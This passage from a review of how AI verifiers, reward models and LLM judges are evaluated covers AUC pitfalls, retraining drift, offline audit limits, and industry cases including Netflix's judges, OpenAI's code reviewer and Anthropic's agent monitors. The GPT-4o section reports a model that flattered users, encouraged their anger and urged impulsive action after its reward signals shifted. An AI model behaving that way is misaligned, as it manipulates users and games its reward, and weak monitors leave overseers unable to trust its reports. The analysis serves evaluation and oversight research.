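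(AUC − q) / (1 − q) and AUC / (1 − q),

within the usual limits of 0 and 1. If the AUC is 0.80 and a third of failures satisfy F, the own-failure AUC is at least 0.70. If the AUC is 0.53 and q is 0.97, it could be anything from 0 to 1. In general, the overall AUC reveals nothing about the own-failure AUC once q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC. The engine results after training were well past this point.

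The overall AUC can also rank two verifiers in the wrong order. Suppose verifier A's own-failure AUC is higher than B's by x, but B's cross AUC is higher than A's by y. B then has the higher overall AUC whenever

q > x / (x + y).

In the engine task, the exact check scored 0.034 higher than the learned verifier on own-failure AUC but 0.019 lower on cross AUC. The learned verifier therefore ranks higher overall when q exceeds 0.64. At the measured q of 0.97, it scored 0.532 and the exact check scored 0.515. The gap is small, but an operator who chose by this score would replace a perfect check with a less accurate model.

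A reversal doesn't always happen. On GSM8K, the learned format verifier had a cross AUC of 0.489 after training, slightly below the exact check's 0.5. The exact check was better on both kinds of failure, so it stayed ahead at every value of q.

Cieślak and Łubiński found a much larger reversal in GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotions. They counted a comment as a success if it showed neither annoyance nor gratitude, and built a simple word-based classifier to detect annoyance. Its AUC was 0.679 for annoyance but 0.442 for overall success, probably because grateful comments look the least annoyed and so scored higher than the successes. Mixing in a score for gratitude lowered the AUC for annoyance to 0.570 but raised the AUC for overall success to 0.681. They searched for this pair after an earlier one, annoyance and disapproval, gave almost a tie. The result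 shows that large reversals are possible with real text, but not how common they are.

A verifier that predicts overall success gets the highest possible overall AUC, so teams that choose verifiers for F by overall AUC will gradually favour ones that also respond to M. This can make selection worse. With trained engine generators, a single classifier for overall success captured about half of the possible improvement from best-of-16 selection. Checking feasibility first and then choosing the design closest to the target mass captured about 90%. Part of that advantage may arise because the mass verifier estimates how far a design is from the target instead of classifying it as pass or fail.

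### What retraining did to verifiers of ECG programs

Cieślak and Łubiński tested what happens when a team acts on a low AUC. They had small language models choose settings for programs that detect heartbeats in ECG recordings. A program met condition F if it was valid and stayed within a device's limits on delay, processor cycles and memory, and it met condition M if it detected heartbeats accurately enough.

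They trained verifiers for F on outputs from the original Llama and Phi generators. Some verifiers were small neural networks, and others were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. All of them ranked the original generators' outputs perfectly on F.

Training the generators then removed most of the failures that a verifier for F needs as examples. Before training, among tasks with at least one success and one failure, the share with no failure of F was 13% for Llama and 36% for Phi. After training, it was 100% in the four Llama runs that could be measured and between 64% and 72% in the six Phi runs.

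Cieślak and Łubiński retrained each verifier on outputs from the trained generators in three ways. The first used labels for overall success, the second used correct labels for F, and the third used labels for F and added an equal number of outputs from the original generator. The table shows each verifier's AUC for F on the original generator's outputs, averaged over ten splits of the test subjects. Before retraining, every verifier had an AUC of 1.000.

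| Generator and verifier | Labels for overall success | Labels for F | Labels for F, plus old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neural network | 0.883 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama, trees | 0.567 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Phi, neural network | 0.908 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Phi, trees | 0.519 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining on overall success lowered the AUC for F by 0.09 to 0.12 in neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 in trees. On outputs from Gemma, a generator not used in training the verifiers, the AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51. The drop for neural networks was much larger on Gemma than on the original generators, so testing on a single generator would have understated the damage.

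The damage also affected which programs the system selected. The verifier for F filtered 16 candidates, and a separate score picked the best of those that passed. With the original verifiers, about 15% of selected programs broke the device's limits, nearly always because none of the 16 met them. After retraining on overall success, this share rose by 1 to 5.5 percentage points and the share of tasks solved fell by 2 to 6 points.

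Correct labels for F prevented nearly all the damage in three of the four cases, but not in the fourth, Llama with trees. If almost every fresh output satisfies F, even perfect labels give the verifier few examples of outputs that violate it. Adding old outputs to the retraining data kept the AUC for F at 1.000 in all four cases.

A test on GoEmotions shows that the old failures matter more than the amount of old data. With eight annoyed comments to learn from, the classifier had an AUC of 0.545 for annoyance. Adding 80 random comments, of which four or five were annoyed on average, raised it only to 0.550. Adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606, and using all 303 raised it to 0.679.

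Retraining on overall success raised the overall AUC, the metric that would have prompted it, in two of the four cases and lowered it in the other two. Cieślak and Łubiński calculated the effect of retraining this way whenever the overall AUC fell by at least 0.05. An operator following this rule would have retrained all four verifiers unnecessarily, lowering their average AUC for F from 1.000 to 0.719 and the share of tasks solved from 53% to 49%. A rule based on the AUC for F would not have triggered any retraining.

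Five of the study's six registered predictions held. The one that failed was that retraining would raise Phi's overall AUC by at least 0.05 with both kinds of verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński kept the record of the predictions themselves, and an earlier pilot had informed three of the six.

The study shows that this kind of damage can happen, but not how large it would be for a modern LLM verifier. The retrained verifiers were all small, the main results come from one benchmark with 12 test subjects, and no experiment trained a generator against a refreshed verifier. A program can also check the ECG limits exactly, so a real system wouldn't need a learned verifier for them. The largest losses came from labels for overall success, so the warning matters most to teams that record whether an output failed but not why. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any existing system follows the whole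 cycle they describe.

### Why verifiers still need fresh data

Leaving a verifier unchanged is also risky, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a theoretical result that training against a reward model with only a small error on its training data can still produce a generator far worse than the best possible one, once the outputs have moved away from that data.

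Developers commonly retrain the reward model as the generator changes, but full retraining every round takes too much computation, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). That paper instead gives the reward model access to the generator's internal states and trains only a small added component each round. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the generator and the reward model together. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* corrects for the change in outputs without collecting new outputs or labels. This is cheaper, but it can't supply examples of a mistake that is missing from the old data.

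How much a refresh helps depends on what the new outputs contain. If the bank in the earlier example starts writing car loan letters, its verifier needs labelled car loan letters, including bad ones. But if the bank still writes only mortgage letters and has stopped quoting the wrong interest rate, the new letters contain almost no examples of that mistake. A verifier retrained only on them could lose the ability to catch it, and nobody would notice until a later generator made the mistake again.

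Repeated retraining creates another problem because the generator's outputs become training data for its future verifier. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this as a game between the generator and the reward model. It proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to the generator's outputs during retraining.

### What stored tests cannot show

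Testing a verifier on saved failures shows whether it still recognises them, but no stored test can reveal a harm that depends on facts missing from its records. Behera and Payal (2026) prove a version of this limit in *Post-Audit Mirage* for verifiers that decide offline whether to approve an update to an AI agent.

In one invented example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records. The stored tests show no violations. In one version of the example, every permission expires before the next shift. In the other, a separate program keeps renewing some permissions, and patients' records later leak through them. The test records don't include whether permissions expire or are renewed, so they are identical in both versions, and no verifier that sees only those records can tell whether the rule is safe.

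The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose a verifier approves the update with probability a, holds it back with probability h and declines to decide with probability r. Because the evidence is the same in both versions, so are these probabilities. Approving is wrong in the harmful version and holding back is wrong in the safe one, so the two error rates are a and h. They add up to 1 − r, which means that

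the larger error rate is at least (1 − r) / 2.

A verifier that declines to decide 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two versions. More computation or a stronger model can't lower this limit. The verifier needs evidence that differs between the versions, or it has to decline more often.

Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated environments for access control, scheduling and shared servers. The environments in each pair produced identical test records but opposite outcomes. Nine offline decision rules made the same choices in both environments, as the proof requires. This confirms that the simulation works as intended, but it doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice.

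Fresh outcomes can distinguish the two situations. Behera and Payal's monitor records whether each case caused harm and which group of people it affected. It approves an update only when the upper bound on every group's harm rate is at most 15%, and holds it back when any group's lower bound is above 15%. Otherwise it makes no decision. The bounds are wide because they stay valid however often someone checks them. For a single group at the usual 95% level, they still extend about 9 percentage points either side of the estimate after 1,000 outcomes.

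On the 272 pairs, the monitor reached the right decision for every environment by 5,000 outcomes. At 1,000 outcomes, it had held back 63% of the harmful updates but had approved none of the safe ones. In harder tests with harm rates closer to the limit, rarer groups and missing outcomes, it was still undecided in about 70% of runs after 20,000 outcomes.

The monitor also relies on each group's harm rate being stable, on harmful outcomes being no more likely to go missing than others, and on the team having listed every affected group in advance. Some outcomes occur only once the update is running, so the team has to start with a limited release to observe them.

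### A safer way to audit and refresh

The first step is to label failures by cause. If a verifier checks for F, someone should record whether each sampled output satisfies F, as well as whether it succeeds overall. The verifier's AUC for F, or its false acceptance rate at the threshold in use, then directly measures how well it checks for F.

This takes more labelling as the generator improves. To find 100 failures of F, someone has to examine about 125 failed outputs when q is 0.2, but more than 3,300 when q is 0.97. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that random labelling can't avoid this extra work. If the generator has stopped breaking F, no amount of labelling will produce an example.

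Teams should therefore save failures while they are still common, recording the task, the output and the cause. The collection needs enough examples of each cause to test the verifier on each one separately, unlike an anchor set used to detect changes in a judge, which can contain any mix of outputs. Outputs used for retraining can't also serve as a fair test, so the team should split the collection into training and test sets.

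The test should also include outputs outside the current generator's usual range, such as those from earlier checkpoints, other generators and unusual tasks, because old failures alone may make the verifier look better than it is. For one of Cieślak and Łubiński's engine generators, the verifier's own-failure AUC was 0.965 on ordinary tasks but 0.821 on tasks beyond the training range. Reviewers should add new failures of F to the stock whenever they find them.

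The team can then compare the verifier's results on stored and fresh failures of F before deciding whether to retrain it.

| Accuracy on stored failures | Accuracy on fresh failures | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Keep the verifier, even if its overall AUC has fallen |
| Unchanged | Lower | Retrain on the new failures together with the stored ones |
| Lower | Unchanged or lower | Look for a change in the verifier, such as an earlier refresh, and consider restoring the old version |
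| Unchanged | Too few to measure | Keep the verifier and search for failures with other generators or harder tasks |

Each time the verifier is retrained, the team should run the old and new versions on stored failures held out from training and on a labelled sample of current outputs. If the new version does better on current outputs but worse on stored failures, it is safer to add more stored failures to the training data and retrain from the old version than to deploy the new one.

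## What teams report from verifiers in use

Reports from companies that run verifiers on real products cover conditions that experiments leave out, such as a changing catalogue and users' reactions. They rarely include a comparison group, so a good outcome doesn't show that the verifier caused it. The company also chooses which figures to publish.

### Netflix's judges for recommendation explanations

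*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges that check the short messages Netflix shows beside recommended titles. A message might call a film a heartfelt holiday romance and compare it with one the member has already watched. During the experiments, the generator wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. Many members can see the same message, so one that a judge wrongly accepts can reach all of them.

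The team started with about 900 labelled explanations, about 54% of them failures. Netflix's writing experts wrote some of them, a language model wrote others that were hard to classify, and the rest came from the generator. Raters gave a written reason for every failure. Failures are much rarer among ordinary outputs, so agreement on this set doesn't show how often the judges' verdicts are wrong in use.

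Each explanation has to meet three criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential, and each criterion has its own judge. Another model tunes each judge by studying its mistakes and rewriting its rubric. Rejecting a bad explanation for the wrong reason also counts as a mistake, because the generator uses the judge's reason to revise its draft. For one criterion, tuning on verdicts alone had almost no effect, while tuning on reasons as well helped the judge catch more bad explanations. For another, the tuned judge caught more bad explanations but also rejected more good ones. Kong and colleagues report only how results changed relative to the original rubrics, not the judges' error rates.

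In production, the generator gets up to three revisions, and the system drops any explanation that still fails. Over 75% of explanations passed within that limit. Revisions also give bad explanations more chances to pass. Suppose the generator can't write a good explanation for a certain title, and the judges wrongly accept 20% of bad drafts. If their mistakes on different drafts are independent, either the first draft or one of the three revisions will pass 59% of the time.

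Netflix tested the whole system for five weeks on tens of millions of members. Compared with members who saw no explanations, those who saw them watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions led to a successful play. Both differences were statistically significant. But no group saw explanations that the judges hadn't checked, so the test doesn't show how much the judges contributed.

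Each week, at least three raters also labelled each of about 300 explanations. The sample included explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or were dropped by the system, with extra weight on new titles. Because the sample included accepted explanations, it could reveal false acceptances. The majority vote was the reference label for both the judges and the individual raters.

No alarm went off during the five weeks, so the team never got to test its retuning procedure for judges in live service. Raters still kept finding faults that the agreement figures didn't show. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing. Others compared stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. Judges and raters follow the same guidelines, so they can agree perfectly and both miss a fault that the guidelines don't cover. When such a fault recurs, Netflix's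 experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges.

### Two weak points in Netflix's monitoring

The alarm compares a judge with the raters on three measures: the share of good explanations it passes, the share of bad ones it rejects, and the share of bad ones it rejects for the right reason. It sounds when

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

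Suppose three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of bad explanations. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the alarm sounds if the judge catches less than 80%. In a harder week, the raters might catch 98%, 86% and 74%. The limit then falls to 62%, and the judge could pass more than a third of bad explanations without setting off the alarm.

Kong and colleagues chose this rule to avoid penalising a judge for cases that people also find hard. That makes sense when deciding whether the judge is worse than a person, but members still see the bad explanations. Raters may also disagree because one of them is careless, or because the guidelines don't fit a new kind of title. If the guidelines don't fit, the alarm becomes less sensitive when the team most needs a warning. Adding a fixed minimum score to the moving one would limit this problem, and a rise in disagreement between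 raters could trigger a separate review.

A standard deviation calculated from three raters is also unreliable. If the judge's and raters' scores all follow the same normal distribution, the judge will fall below the limit about 11% of the time by chance. If the raters' true average and spread were known, this would happen about 2% of the time. Five weeks without an alarm could mean that the judges did well or that the raters disagreed widely, and the published results don't include the scores needed to tell which.

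The other weak point is how Kong and colleagues interpret the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt. They tested four generators, and the weakest had fewer than half its explanations accepted after 12 revisions. They conclude that a sustained fall in the first-attempt pass rate points to a worse generator rather than a changed verifier. But they varied only the generator, so they couldn't tell how a stricter verifier would affect the rate. In the running example, a stricter verifier can lower the pass rate as much as a worse generator does.

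Netflix's weekly labels could help show whether the judge has become stricter, because a stricter judge would drop more explanations that raters consider good. Rescoring a fixed set of explanations would separate the two causes more directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

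OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that rate their responses. In one update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The user ratings plausibly contributed, since they can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

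Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided that the favourable user results outweighed the testers' doubts.

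The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts their ratings.

Willison (2025) argues on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than its expert testers' doubts. The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show how reliable such doubts are. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that caused no trouble.

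After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

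In its later account, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. These commitments give experts' doubts more influence, but they don't specify how strong a doubt has to be to block a release.

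### OpenAI's automated code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that reviews proposed code changes and comments on possible bugs. It can search the whole codebase and run code. OpenAI uses it on every proposed change inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

The team deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They describe the value of a comment as

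P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a correct comment would save an hour, it is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If it would save only 10 minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. So the reviewer should need more confidence to mention a small fault than a serious one.

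The team measured usefulness by how often a comment led the author to change the code, which happened 52.7% of the time. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive. To measure false alarms, people judged whether comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects were correct and important. The specially trained reviewer made a smaller share of incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5 given only the changed lines. The report shows these false-alarm rates only in charts.

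The share of comments that lead to a change can differ from the share that are correct, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or follow an incorrect one. Authors often made the changes with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, which is also the model behind the reviewer. If Codex makes the same mistake in both roles, an incorrect comment could lead to an incorrect change and still count as useful.

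These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. To estimate that, the team tested a new version of the reviewer on bugs that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. The new version found a large share of them, even with little computation. But the test can't include bugs that both the earlier version and the people missed, so the results probably overstate the share of all bugs that the reviewer catches.

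Because the same model writes and reviews code, the team also watches for signs that it is getting worse at finding its own mistakes. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two kinds of change may differ. The gap is weak evidence at most that the reviewer is worse at checking its own model's code, but in their test on known bugs, it also found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code at every level of computation. Planting the same bugs in both kinds of code would be a more direct check.

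Trębacz and colleagues also advise against using one verifier for both training and review. In training, they tolerate false alarms to catch more mistakes, and the verifier can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to guess what the author intended. If the generator trained against this reviewer, it might learn overcautious habits that score well with the reviewer but annoy users.

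They mention that merged code now needs fewer follow-up fixes, which would be better evidence about missed bugs than reactions to comments. But they give no figures and no comparison with teams that didn't use the reviewer.

### Anthropic's ratings of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied this scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, to internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic says in its post that its own models made the ratings.

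These ratings need checking against those of people who know the work, but the press coverage describes no such check and gives no rate of agreement between the two. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that the company thinks other developers could produce the same measure with their own data and third-party validation.

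If Claude really led very little work in February, the low figure for that month means the rating models wrongly rated at most about 1% of other work as led by Claude. At the same error rate in August, such mistakes would account for less than one point of the 26%.

But the error rate may have changed. By August, AI was doing at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work, so many more tasks were probably near the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads". The company could also have changed the rating model, or its staff could have started describing their work differently in the records.

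To test this, Anthropic could have the current rating model rescore the February records and staff rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 tasks from August, the staff estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, enough to tell whether 26% is roughly right.

Anthropic also reported figures from the systems that monitor its AI agents. According to Mint, one system checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions it analysed in August. Another looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the most serious cases a week. Reviewing only flagged cases can't show how many harmful actions the monitors miss.

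### Two small audits

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python program for each statement to check the model's answers. Because a language model wrote these programs, someone still has to find out whether they check the right thing, even though they are not learned verifiers.

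One of the researchers, who has graduate-level training in the subject, judged 177 of the programs' decisions. The answers came from several versions of the trained generator, including 146 from versions trained with the programs as the reward. The audit therefore covered the kind of outputs most likely to exploit a flaw in the programs.

| Program's decision | Number checked | Expert agreed | Expert disagreed |
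|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 |
| Total | 177 | 173 (97.7%) | 4 |

The paper's 2% "false-accept rate" is the share of acceptances that were wrong, not the share of bad answers that pass. The two figures are almost equal if the programs accept half of all answers, but if they accept 90%, the same results imply that about 15% of bad answers pass. With only 101 acceptances checked, the true share of wrong acceptances could be as high as 7%.

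Zouak and colleagues say that they traced none of the errors to a faulty program. This is hard to reconcile with one of the two wrong acceptances, where the answer satisfied the remaining assumptions but did not contradict the conclusion. The program was supposed to check for that contradiction. The two wrong rejections came from a misleading description of the required format and a supposedly false statement that was actually true. The audit supports using the programs for training, but a single author made all the judgments, so another expert should repeat it.

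In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested whether three language models could judge how much practical detail remained in answers to biology questions after safety filtering. Mahato set the passing standards before collecting the results and would make claims about the answers' content only if at least two models from different families passed.

The main test included pairs of answers that differed by one known edit, such as an added or removed instruction. Each model scored both answers on several qualities at once, and its scores had to move in the right direction. None of the models passed the full test, which had 7,200 judgments.

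| Measure | Required | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid output with supporting evidence | At least 98% | 84.0% | 97.6% | 82.1% |
| Correct direction overall | At least 90% | 59.4% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| Correct direction on the worst criterion | At least 80% | 21.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Comparison reversed when answers swapped places | At most 10% | 20.1% | 14.2% | 13.4% |

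This audit repeated an earlier one in which Mahato's analysis program had compared the wrong scores. Mahato corrected the program after seeing the results, and all three models still failed. The repeat used the corrected program, unchanged, on new outputs, so the results in the table don't depend on a correction chosen to fit the data.

The models did much better when Mahato asked only whether one answer contained more, less or the same amount of a particular kind of detail. Claude was right 93.1% of the time, o4-mini 88.5% and Gemini 79.0%. Mahato had designated these tests in advance as diagnostic only, so a model could not qualify through them. In a follow-up with new edits, a similar question format still helped, but accuracy across the three models was only 71.7%, far below what was needed.

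Another format in the follow-up shows why unusable outputs have to count as failures. Models had to quote the changed passage, classify it and compare the answers in a strict format. They were right 97% of the time when their output was usable, but most of it wasn't, and Claude produced 3 usable outputs out of 480. Across all cases, the models were right only 42.5% of the time.

Flaws in the test may partly explain the results. The inserted sentences used placeholders, such as an instruction to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value. Mahato counted this as adding exact parameters, but a model could reasonably decide that it contained none. No independent expert checked these reference labels. The models failed this test, but they may still be able to recognise practical detail in real answers.

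### What each team labelled and what would have changed its mind

| Case | Evidence from people | How often | What would have counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's judges | About 900 labels at first, then about 300 explanations with three or more raters each | Weekly during the test | A score more than two standard deviations below the average rater |
| GPT-4o update | User ratings and expert testers' impressions | Before release | No stated limit for flattery |
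| OpenAI's code reviewer | Code changes, reactions and ratings of comments | Changes and reactions during use; no schedule given for ratings | No published limit |
| Anthropic's index | No human check described in the press coverage | Not reported | Not reported |
| Counterexample programs | One expert's view of 177 decisions | Once | No limit set in advance |
| Biology verifiers | No human labels; the edits supplied the expected answers | Two rounds | Missing any of the fixed standards |

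Netflix's schedule requires at least 900 individual ratings a week, which is a lot of work but a small number compared with hundreds of thousands of explanations. Netflix is also the only case in which people regularly check both accepted and rejected outputs. OpenAI's figures for its code reviewer are based only on the comments it makes, so they don't reflect the bugs it misses.

Only Mahato's standards led a team to reject its verifiers. Because the standards were fixed in advance, the team could not use the better results from the simpler questions to support its planned claim. OpenAI had no such standards for GPT-4o, and it weighed the testers' doubts only after it had the favourable user results.
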